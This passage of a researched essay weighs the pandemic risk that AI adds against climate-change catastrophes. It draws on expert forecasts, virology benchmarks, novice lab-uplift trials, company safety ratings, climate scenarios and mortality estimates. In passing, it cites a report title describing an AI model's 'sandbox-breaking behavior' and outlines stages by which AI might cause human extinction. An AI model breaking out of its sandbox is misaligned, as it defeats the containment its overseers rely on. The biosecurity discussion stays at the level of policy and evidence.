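The most widely cited estimate comes from a 2025 survey summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity (the prevention of biological accidents and attacks) and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

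The experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. The institute then described 13 things that AI might become able to do and asked how each would change the estimate. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test about failed experiments. If AI managed that by early 2026, the median expert thought the yearly risk would be 1.5%, or about one epidemic every 67 years. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

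The two figures differ by 1.2 percentage points a year, and this difference is the usual basis for saying that AI adds a lot to pandemic risk. The higher figure is five times the lower one.

The institute also asked about safeguards, using a different scenario in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. The median risk estimate for that scenario was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their most advanced models under their own control and stopped users from bypassing the models' safety rules, and if companies that sell synthetic genetic material screened their customers and orders. In the experts' judgement, these measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added.

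These answers are somewhat inconsistent. If we take them literally, the experts thought that AI passing a written test was slightly more dangerous than AI enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus, even though the second would be a far greater achievement. But the gap is only a quarter of a percentage point, which means little because their estimates were probably not that precise. The answers suggest that the experts expected advanced AI to increase the risk several-fold and thought that policy could prevent most of that increase.

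### The virology test

The test in the survey was the Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio. It has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Scientists usually learn to answer such questions through years of practice, so the test is a better guide to practical skill than one on textbook facts.

Virologists averaged 22.1% on test questions within their own specialties, while the leading AI model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. The model outscored 94% of the virologists. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found in April 2025 that o3 had already matched the best team, which most survey respondents had expected only after 2030. By 2026 the newest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

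AI has therefore met the condition under which the experts put the risk at 1.5%, but that does not mean the risk is now 1.5%. The experts mostly expected AI to beat the best virologists in the 2030s, and they may have assumed that a system able to do so would have many other abilities too. AI reached the required score before it had all of those abilities.

A later survey supports this reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made after o3 had matched the best team. The event was slightly broader than before, since it included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people, and accidents as well as attacks. Even so, the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The forecasters were different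 this time, and some may not have known about o3's score, but they clearly did not treat the test as a reason to expect five times the risk.

There are good reasons to be careful with the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent AI model, states that the test measures practical virology knowledge and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details are relevant, or even that the experiment has failed.

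### Trials with beginners

The useful measure here is uplift, or how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other existing tools. Researchers measure it by comparing the results of a group given AI and the internet with those of a group given only the internet. Laws and treaties on biological weapons restrict what they can test, so they usually choose harmless tasks that need similar skills.

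AI helps beginners a lot with written and computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little knowledge of biology. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds, could program, and did longer computer tasks. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet.

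On SecureBio's test, beginners with AI scored 28%, above the virologists' average. The newest AI models scored about twice as high on their own. Some of that gap may come from differences between models, but the gap suggests that beginners fail to get many of the good answers an AI system can give, or fail to recognise them.

Laboratory work is much harder to study, and the earlier public trials had ten participants or fewer. The main evidence now comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran this trial in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety filters off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions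 over eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together represented the skills needed to make a virus. The trial used a harmless virus, and nobody taught the participants how to do the work.

| Result | Internet and AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the easiest core task, growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

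AI made no significant difference to the main result, but it helped more with intermediate steps. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI may have made success less likely.

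The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the AI of mid-2025, and weaker evidence against a moderate one. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit by chance. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The participants' opinions fit the modest result. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because a video shows how to handle equipment, while a chatbot only describes it. Over the weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less helpful, while the group without it increasingly believed it would have helped them. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

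Other features of the trial could bias its result in either direction. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to find materials or combine the tasks into one project, so their job was easier than a real attacker's. But they had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. In reflections published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, one of the people who ran the trial considers the result very informative but stresses that it addresses only one danger, a beginner working alone. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts would be much harder.

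Two later analyses from SecureBio challenge the view that laboratory skill is a strong natural barrier, which the beginners' result seemed at first to support. People often call this skill tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. They focused on a task that required people to make some choices on a computer before starting the hands-on work. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that at most 29 had used a combination of choices that could have worked. Their success rate was 41%, so hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle than it had appeared. In many cases, the AI had given bad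 advice.

This matters because AI companies can correct bad advice more easily than they can teach manual skill through a screen. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes the 2025 models made, and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, though not necessarily a lot more, since most people who had made workable choices still failed.

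*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more generally that biosecurity experts rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience, because basic laboratory skills may be enough to do harm. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow human cells, which many people had expected them to fail to do. But more than nine in ten of the same group failed to complete the core tasks, even with every material supplied, so inexperience still seems to be a considerable obstacle.

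### How the trial changed the forecasts

Before learning the trial's results, the forecasters in the later survey gave a median prediction that 12% of people would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' predictions, 30% and 40%, were the least accurate.

After learning the results, 65 of the 77 revisited their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nearly half left their estimate unchanged, which is reasonable, since most of the uncertainty about such an outbreak concerns things the trial did not test, such as how many people want to cause one.

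Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how they would estimate the yearly risk if a similar trial with newer models gave a different result. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half succeeded. The comparable estimate with no large uplift was 0.3%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would therefore raise their estimate by about 0.4 percentage points, a third of the increase that forecasters in the first survey associated with a written test.

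They thought such a gain was unlikely soon. Their median prediction was that the AI group would have a success rate of 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. These predictions may be too low, given how early AI matched the best virologists on the written test.

### What the companies report

AI companies test new models before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. When OpenAI first applied the rating, in 2025, it said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model met this definition. OpenAI also treats the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 as High. According to Notebookcheck, GPT-6 Astra has the same rating and remains below the top level because it can't yet create a new deadly virus entirely on its own.

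Anthropic uses two thresholds for how much a model can help people make biological or chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known kind of weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether the model has crossed the lower threshold, but treats it as having done so. Anthropic concludes that the model has not crossed the higher one, and judges the catastrophic risk with its safeguards in place to be "low, but still not negligible".

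In the tests behind that judgement, biology experts gave the model's help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any model the top score, which is for insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. The model also made errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch, including quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten and figures that turned out to be guesses. This supports the idea that AI currently helps trained people more reliably than it helps beginners.

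Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Its system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports modest gains, and Anthropic again concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. In a 16-hour research exercise, no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for a slightly earlier model. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold but complains that Anthropic has not explained what result would have changed its conclusion.

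These ratings are weaker evidence of the size of the risk than they might seem. A company can rate a model "High" without having found serious uplift, because the rating means only that the company can't rule it out. As METR points out, companies used to rule out danger by showing that a model knew less than experts did. Models now outscore experts on most such tests, so companies can no longer do this and take precautions instead.

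Some of the precautions work much better than others. Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most requests for biology research, but organisations can apply for access to the less restricted model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's model refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best models refused more than 90%.

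AI programs built for biology have much weaker protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such programs, only 3% of which had any safeguards. People can also download many of them and run them outside anyone's control. The experts' 0.4% figure assumed that companies kept control of their most advanced models and that sellers of genetic material in all major economies screened their orders, so it applies to a safer world than the present one.

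### Protection against disease

An estimate of the pandemic risk AI adds should subtract its benefits, which come mostly from spotting outbreaks early, diagnosing patients, and designing vaccines and medicines. Health agencies could use machine-learning estimates of outbreak risk, like those of Fanelli and colleagues, to decide where to look for new infections.

AI systems can now help scientists choose experiments and design new proteins, which could shorten the search for a drug. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that the United Kingdom had set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million.

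Research that protects people and research that endangers them can be hard to tell apart. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. These viruses cannot infect people, and doctors might eventually use them to treat bacterial infections, but the work also shows that AI can design a working virus.

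In one of Anthropic's exercises, five biologists, each working with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams had a specialist in plant diseases. Those two scored slightly higher overall, but the best team without a specialist beat one of them on every measure. AI had largely made up for missing expertise, and people fear it will do the same for attackers.

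Before a vaccine can protect a population, someone has to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it, and AI speeds up those stages less than it speeds up design. But defenders have large advantages of their own. They can work openly, they have far more money and trained staff, and a good vaccine protects against natural pandemics as well as human-caused ones.

None of the surveys measured this wider benefit, but we can work out how large it would have to be to offset the added risk. If AI adds 0.4 percentage points a year to the risk and the base rate of natural pandemics as intense as COVID-19 is 0.8% a year, AI would have to prevent half of those pandemics. If AI adds 1.2 points, preventing all of them would not be enough. With the higher base rate of 2.4%, AI would have to prevent a sixth of them if it adds 0.4 points and half if it adds 1.2. Preventing a sixth seems quite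 possible over a few decades, but preventing half would be a historic achievement.

### A break-even calculation

The estimates for AI and climate change can now go side by side. Since climate change's share of any rise in pandemic risk is unknown, it is more useful to ask how large that share would have to be for the two causes to add the same amount:

break-even share = AI's added risk ÷ total rise in the yearly risk of a pandemic

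This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. The commonly quoted risk of a pandemic like COVID-19 is 2% a year. If that risk tripled, it would rise by 4 percentage points. AI's added risk in the first survey is 1.2 points, so climate change would match AI if it caused 30% of the rise (1.2 ÷ 4).

The 2% predates the correction by Marani and colleagues, so the table also uses their corrected 0.8% and the 2.4% from counting pandemics since 1900. It shows the break-even share for each base rate and for three estimates of what AI adds, assuming in every case that the risk triples.

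| AI's added risk per year | Base rate 0.8% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 2.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points (AI matches the best virologists on the test) | 75% | 30% | 25% |
| 0.4 points (a new trial finds fivefold laboratory uplift) | 25% | 10% | 8% |
| 0.1 points (AI helps many people make a virus, but both safeguards are in place) | 6% | 3% | 2% |

For pandemics that spread through the air, the evidence suggests that climate change causes only a small share of the rise, perhaps well below 20%. If so, AI adds more risk than climate change everywhere in the top row. In the bottom row, climate change adds more even if it causes only a tenth of the rise. Which one adds more risk therefore depends heavily on whether governments and companies adopt the safeguards and whether those safeguards work.

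The assumption that the risk will triple favours climate change as the likelier source. If the risk rose by only half from a base rate of 2%, the total rise would be 1 percentage point. Even if climate change caused the entire rise, it would contribute less than an added risk of 1.2 points from AI.

**Different severities.** The two sides of the calculation also describe different events. The AI surveys asked about outbreaks that kill 100,000 people. COVID-19 killed about 2.5 million people a year by official counts, 25 times as many, and most outbreaks that pass the lower threshold would never reach the higher one. If human-caused epidemics followed the pattern that Marani and colleagues found in the historical record, with its power of −0.71, only about a tenth of those that killed 100,000 people in a year would be as intense as COVID-19:

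25^(−0.71) ≈ 0.10

AI's added risk of a pandemic on that scale would then be about 0.12 points, not 1.2. The break-even share would fall from 75% to about 8% with the corrected base rate, or from 30% to 3% with the commonly quoted one. This adjustment would reverse the ranking for many plausible values, but it may be too large. The historical pattern comes from natural epidemics, and someone trying to kill as many people as possible might choose something worse than nature usually produces. An accidental release might follow the historical pattern more closely.

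The AI estimates are for 2028, while the tripling would take decades. If the yearly risk rises steadily from 0.8% in 2027 to 2.4% in 2050, it will be only 0.07 percentage points higher in 2028, from all causes combined. AI would therefore add more risk that year than climate change could, even after the adjustment for severity. By 2050, further warming would have made its full contribution, but a forecast about AI in 2028 is very weak evidence about the AI, vaccines and safeguards of 2050.

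The starting points also differ. The rise due to climate change comes from future warming, while the 1.2 points come from AI reaching a level it had already attained in 2025. In a comparison that starts today, that increase is therefore part of the present risk. The first survey's figure does not measure how much risk further progress in AI will add.

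## Estimating the other catastrophes climate change could cause

Most of the deaths people fear from warming would come from causes such as heat, hunger, floods and war rather than pandemics. Each of these four could kill on a large scale, and the toll depends heavily on how hot the planet gets.

### Where warming is heading

By 2025 human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C, according to Anderson's *Planet on Course to Permanently Breach 1.5°C Limit by 2030* (2026). Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports the UN Environment Programme's latest annual estimates. Warming could reach 2.8 °C by 2100 if current policies continue, 2.6 °C if countries carry out their climate pledges and keep up similar efforts, and 2.1 °C if they also meet their net-zero targets. The Climate Action Tracker, a group of research institutes, puts warming under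 current policies at 2.7 °C, according to LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action*.

UNEP's 2.8 °C is a level that warming will probably stay below, not a best guess. The 2025 edition gave the same figure, and Tandon and Keating's *UNEP* (2025) explains that warming had a 66% chance of staying below it, which left a one-in-three chance of more. For the 2026 edition, Geekweek's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026) reports a 10% risk of more than 3.4 °C.

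Climate modellers have agreed on seven new scenarios for future emissions, which will inform the next assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the new and old scenarios through 841 versions of a simple climate model, which gives a fuller picture of the uncertainty.

| Emissions scenario | Median warming in 2100 | 5–95% range |
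|---|---|---|
| New "low" scenario, with rapid cuts | 1.8 °C | 1.3–2.7 °C |
| New "medium" scenario, with current policies | 2.9 °C | 2.2–3.9 °C |
| New "high" scenario, with policies rolled back | 3.3 °C | 2.6–4.4 °C |
| Highest scenario of the early 2010s (RCP8.5) | 4.9 °C | 3.7–6.5 °C |

Each row is based on one emissions scenario, so its range comes from uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and how much of the carbon dioxide will stay in the air. Under current policies, there is about a 3% chance of reaching 4 °C by 2100. The scenarios have no assigned probabilities, so nobody can combine them into one overall chance of 4 °C. If governments abandon their climate policies, the chance would be higher than 3%.

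Many of the most frightening climate projections come from RCP8.5. Its designers meant it as a worst case, though writers often presented it as what would happen without climate policy. It assumed a fivefold increase in coal use and was at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy projections available at the time. The new set of scenarios drops it as implausible because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted some climate policies, and emissions have grown more slowly than it assumed.

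*On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) puts the average no-policy projection at about 3.5 °C. Measured against that projection, policy and technology have lowered expected warming by about 0.7 °C, so less than half of the gap between RCP8.5 and today's path is real progress. UNEP's figures imply more progress, because UNEP estimates that the policies in place in 2015 would have led to just below 4 °C of warming.

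The same three scientists give two reasons to remain concerned. The IPCC now expects more harm at any given level of warming than it used to, so a cooler forecast doesn't reduce expected damage by as much. The planet will also keep warming for as long as net carbon dioxide emissions stay above zero, so a comparison that stops in 2100 leaves out later risk. On current policies, the chance of exceeding 4 °C rises to about 25% by 2150, and in the new high scenario it is around 60%.

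### How warming kills

Of climate change's effects, heat kills most directly, by straining the heart and other organs. Older people and outdoor workers are most at risk. The Lancet Countdown (2025), a yearly review of health and climate by 128 experts, estimates that heat kills an average of 546,000 people a year. Rich regions are affected too. Europe had about 62,000 heat deaths in 2024, according to the Potsdam Institute's *New Lancet Europe report shows increase in heat‑attributable deaths* (2026).

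Accounts of the Lancet Countdown give different figures for the rise in heat deaths since the 1990s. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre gives 23%, while Mathur, in *One person dies from extreme heat every minute worldwide*, gives 63%. Both are probably right, because the first figure seems to be the rise in the death rate and the second the rise in the number of deaths. The world's population grew by nearly a third over the period, so a 23% rise in the death rate would mean roughly 60% more deaths.

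Climate change caused only some of the 546,000 heat deaths, because heat also killed people before the planet warmed. *The burden of heat-related mortality attributable to recent human-induced climate change* (Vicedo-Cabrera et al., 2021) compared deaths in 732 places with the number expected in a simulated world without human-caused warming. It attributed 37% of summer heat deaths to the warming, with a range across places and methods from about 21% to 76%. Applying 37% to the Lancet Countdown's total gives about 200,000 deaths a year from human-caused warming.

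Climate change also makes winters milder. Qi Zhao and colleagues (2021) estimated that cold contributes to about 4.6 million deaths a year worldwide, more than nine times as many as heat. Between 2000 and 2019, the share of deaths linked to cold fell by more than the share linked to heat rose. Better housing and health care may explain much of that fall, and the balance worsens as warming continues, especially in hot, poor countries that gain little from milder winters. Still, a count of the deaths warming adds should subtract the lives that milder winters save, which many publicly cited estimates don't do.

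Climate change can also kill more slowly, through hunger. Drought and heat cut harvests, food prices rise, and the poorest families eat less. Undernourished children then die of infections they would otherwise survive, such as diarrhoea and pneumonia, so counts of famine victims rarely include them.

Floods and storms get far more attention than their current death toll would suggest. The World Meteorological Organization found that weather disasters killed more than 50,000 people a year in the 1970s and fewer than 20,000 a year in the 2010s, even though the number of recorded disasters rose. Forecasts, warnings and shelters account for much of the decline. This is some of the best evidence that people can adapt, but these protections depend on working governments and help less against droughts than against cyclones.

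Displacement mostly kills indirectly, through crowding, lost income and poor medical care. The World Bank's *Groundswell* project estimated that climate change could force up to 216 million people to move within their own countries by 2050. Many of them would move from farms to cities and survive, so we can infer little about the number of deaths from the number of people displaced.

### Yearly deaths later in the century

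The Spectator Australia columnist's figure of 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 comes from a 2014 WHO assessment. For 2030, WHO's researchers projected about 95,000 deaths from childhood undernutrition, 60,000 from malaria, 48,000 from diarrhoea and 38,000 from heat among older people. They assumed that economies would keep growing and health care would keep improving. They left out river floods, water shortages, economic damage and war, so the total is best read as a partial count of the deaths warming could cause.

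Daniel Bressler's *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) extended the projection to 2100. It added published estimates of how temperature affects death rates to a standard economic model of climate change. It estimated 83 million extra deaths between 2020 and 2100, or about a million a year, if the world warmed by 4.1 °C. If the world warmed by 2.4 °C, the estimate was 9 million, or about 110,000 a year. The additional 1.7 °C of warming therefore multiplied the deaths by about nine. The current path of 2.8 °C is much closer to the lower scenario, but no simple rule gives the number of deaths at that temperature.

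Bressler's figures cover only the direct effects of heat and cold. They also depend on future incomes, because air conditioning and hospitals save lives. In most of the new scenarios, projected income per person in 2100 is 10 to 25% lower than in the previous set, which would leave people less protected at the same temperature.

LSHTM's *Climate change inaction costs millions of lives each year, report warns* (2025) gives a much larger figure, attributing millions of deaths a year to climate inaction and continued dependence on fossil fuels. Air pollution from burning those fuels accounts for about 2.5 million of them. Preventing these deaths is a strong reason to replace coal and oil, but soot would harm people's lungs just as much if the planet weren't warming, so an estimate of what warming adds should exclude them.

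All of these projections are far below Kemp and colleagues' lower threshold of about 800 million deaths. Bressler's higher estimate, spread over eighty years, is about a tenth of that threshold and more than four times the death toll of COVID-19.

### The tail

Warming would kill hundreds of millions of people only if something went much worse than the central projections. The climate might, for example, be very sensitive to carbon dioxide. Hausfather's 841 model versions include sensitivities of up to about 5 °C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, and the hottest outcomes in the table come from the most sensitive versions.

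A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the climate system changes in a way that is hard to reverse. The most discussed example involves the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Warming and fresh water from melting ice make the northern surface water lighter, so less of it sinks and the circulation slows. The slower current carries less salt north, which makes the surface water lighter still. If the circulation collapsed, northern Europe would cool sharply and the tropical rain belts would shift, disrupting the monsoons that farmers in Africa and Asia depend on.

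In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that the Atlantic overturning circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) looked further ahead, using the few climate simulations that continue for centuries. The northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of runs with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. These are percentages of model runs, and nobody knows whether the models are a fair sample of the real ocean's behaviour. The high-emissions runs also used a scenario that modellers have now dropped, the successor to RCP8.5. But the low-emissions result means that meeting the climate targets might not remove the danger.

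**Simultaneous harvest failures.** A collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation would probably take decades, but harvests could fail in several countries in a single year. Trade normally protects people from a bad harvest because they can buy grain from another region. That protection could fail for maize if the four countries that supply 87% of the world's exports all had bad harvests together. *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks* (Tigchelaar et al., 2018) estimates that the chance of all four losing more than a tenth of their crop in the same year is close to zero in today's climate, 7% at 2 °C of warming and 86% at 4 °C.

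Those odds assume that nobody breeds more heat-tolerant maize, which is pessimistic over several decades. A shortfall in exports is also far less severe than mass starvation. Much of the world's maize feeds livestock or becomes fuel, and governments could divert it to people. It is hard to predict whether they would do so quickly and share it with countries that could no longer afford to import food. Exporting countries have often responded to shortages by banning exports, which raised prices for everyone else.

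### *Climate Endgame* and its critics

Kemp and colleagues argue that scientists have neglected outcomes of this kind. They cite analyses of IPCC reports in which warming of 3 °C or more received less attention than its probability warranted. They take such warming seriously partly because climatic changes played a role in all five great mass extinctions and in the fall or transformation of many past societies. They also argue that disasters can combine, so that a society weakened by failed harvests is less able to withstand a war or an epidemic. Studying each danger separately would then underestimate the total risk.

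"Climate Endgame" proposes research into whether warming could drive mass extinctions, how it could kill large numbers of people, how far social and political breakdown could spread, and how these risks interact with other global dangers. About 30 million people now live in places where the average annual temperature exceeds 29 °C. The paper projects that this number could reach two billion by 2070, and that the affected area would include parts of two nuclear-armed states.

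That projection assumed rapid population growth in hot countries and an emissions scenario that produces 3.7 °C of warming by 2100 in Hausfather's analysis, more than any of the seven new scenarios. The number is therefore probably too high for the current path, but a fraction of it would still expose hundreds of millions of people to heat that very few people experience today.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie (2022) replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understudied nor overstated* that researchers had already given extreme warming too much attention, citing thousands of studies that used RCP8.5 or its successor. The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of research. Many studies feed an extreme temperature into a crop model, but few examine what governments, markets and armies would do next. The retirement of RCP8.5 supports the critics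 on how likely extreme emissions are, but does little to fill the gap in research on their social consequences.

The case against extinction is stronger. In 2023 a Vox writer argued that climate change will kill millions of people, directly and indirectly, but will not end human life. The writer said this was consistent with the IPCC's projections and the views of most climate scientists, and considered the most extreme outcomes very unlikely but worth researching.

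In his book-length *Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022), John Halstead built several models of the risk that warming would directly cause human extinction, and struggled to get an estimate above one in 100,000 from any of them. Part of his reasoning is that mammals thrived about 50 million years ago, when the Earth was more than 10 °C hotter than it is now. Even after extreme warming, large areas in the far north and south would remain cool enough to live in and farm.

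This argument has gaps. The ancient warming was mostly much slower, and the mammals that lived through it didn't depend on wheat, ports and electricity grids. But those differences matter more to whether billions could die than to whether everyone would. Humans would go extinct only if no group survived anywhere, and neither Kemp and colleagues nor their critics have described a convincing way for heat or hunger alone to cause that. Halstead's number comes from models of events that have never happened, so its precision means little, but it would have to be a thousand times too low for the direct risk to reach 1%.

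### War, state failure and weak health systems

Halstead's low figure covers direct effects, and much of the remaining concern is about war. Crop failures, for example, could push people into armed groups or set farmers and herders against each other over water and land. *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Katharine Mach and colleagues, 2019) reports the judgements of 11 experts who had reached conflicting conclusions about this. Their best estimates were that climate had influenced 3 to 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. All agreed that poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence had mattered more.

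The experts expected climate's influence on conflict to grow, and put the chance that it would substantially increase the risk at 13% with 2 °C of warming and 26% with 4 °C. These estimates are opinions about conditions no modern society has experienced, but they deserve some weight because the group included sceptics.

Syria shows how hard it is to settle a single case, because two studies disagree about every step from warming to the war there. Colin Kelley and colleagues (2015) found that warming had made the severe drought before the 2011 uprising two to three times as likely, and argued that the drought drove as many as 1.5 million people from the countryside into crowded cities. Jan Selby and colleagues (2017) found no clear and reliable evidence that human-caused warming had contributed to the drought. They also concluded that the migration was probably much smaller, that the government's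 economic policies explained much of it, and that nobody had shown that the migrants played a significant part in the uprising.

The evidence is clearer that disasters kill by disabling health care. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, the authorities first counted 64 deaths. Researchers at George Washington University later estimated 2,975 over the following six months, when much of the island had no electricity and many people could not get treatment. We can't tell from one storm what share of such deaths warming causes, but as warming makes the strongest storms more intense, more places will face failures like this.

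Civil wars and storms would not kill a tenth of humanity. A nuclear war might, but there is little evidence on whether warming makes one more likely, because Mach's experts assessed conflict within countries and no one has observed a war between nuclear powers over food or water. Even a small effect would matter. To use invented figures, suppose the chance of a large nuclear war this century is 10% without further warming, and that warming raises it by a twentieth, to 10.5%. The added risk of one in 200 would be 500 times Halstead's ceiling for direct extinction. The outcomes differ, since a nuclear war could kill billions without killing everyone, but the example shows why people who dismiss climate change as a direct cause of extinction may still take it seriously as a risk factor for catastrophe.

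### Whether AI belongs among the climate risks

Some critics of AI argue that its most certain harm is to the climate, because the data centres that run it use so much electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that all data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3%. Much of this is for ordinary computing such as video and online shopping, although AI is the main reason for the growth.

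Hattiangadi and colleagues put the AI industry's share of world energy consumption at 3% by 2030, which looks very much like the IEA's figure for electricity alone. Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so 3% of electricity is well under 1% of energy.

Emissions are smaller again. The IEA put those from data centres' electricity at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5% of the total from burning fuel, and expected about 300 million tonnes by 2035. UNEP's 2026 report provides a way to turn that into warming. By its estimate, 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide raise peak warming by about 0.1 °C. If data centres emitted 300 million tonnes every year from 2027 to 2100, the total would be about 22 billion tonnes:

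22 ÷ 200 × 0.1 °C ≈ 0.01 °C

Al Gore, the former US vice-president and climate campaigner, is among those who consider AI's share of emissions small, and this calculation supports him. Even if those emissions ran at 500 million tonnes a year, the extra warming would be about 0.02 °C. The IEA also estimated that wide use of existing AI tools, such as those that make power grids and factories more efficient, could cut emissions by several times what data centres add, but it warned that such use is not guaranteed.

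The 0.01 °C estimate may be too low. Data centres are growing quickly and may exceed the IEA's forecast, which predates the latest surge in construction. They can also keep old coal plants running. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, and NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) attributes the rise to higher electricity demand and a recovery in coal power. Data centres contributed to that demand, along with homes, factories and air conditioning.

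Bressler estimated one extra death by 2100 for every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. At that rate, 300 million tonnes would cause about 68,000 deaths. His estimate assumes 4.1 °C of warming, so the number on the current path would be lower, perhaps by half or more. Tens of thousands of deaths for each year of operation would be a serious harm for any industry to cause, but they would be less than 1% of the deaths from all carbon dioxide emissions. Counting them under AI instead of climate change would therefore not change which source ranks first.

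## Estimating the other catastrophes AI could cause

Researchers can count the people who die in heatwaves and estimate how many would die in a hotter world. AI has killed few people so far, so estimates of its worst effects start from smaller incidents and from arguments about what would make a larger one possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks such arguments into stages: something goes wrong, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and society fails to recover. Each stage needs its own evidence. For example, evidence that an AI system can break into a power company's computers doesn't show that engineers would be unable to restore power.

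Writers on AI also use "catastrophic" in different ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses it for harms that affect about 10% of the world's population, whereas Kemp and colleagues set their lower threshold at the death of 10%. Mass unemployment could meet the first threshold without coming near the second.

### Attacks on infrastructure

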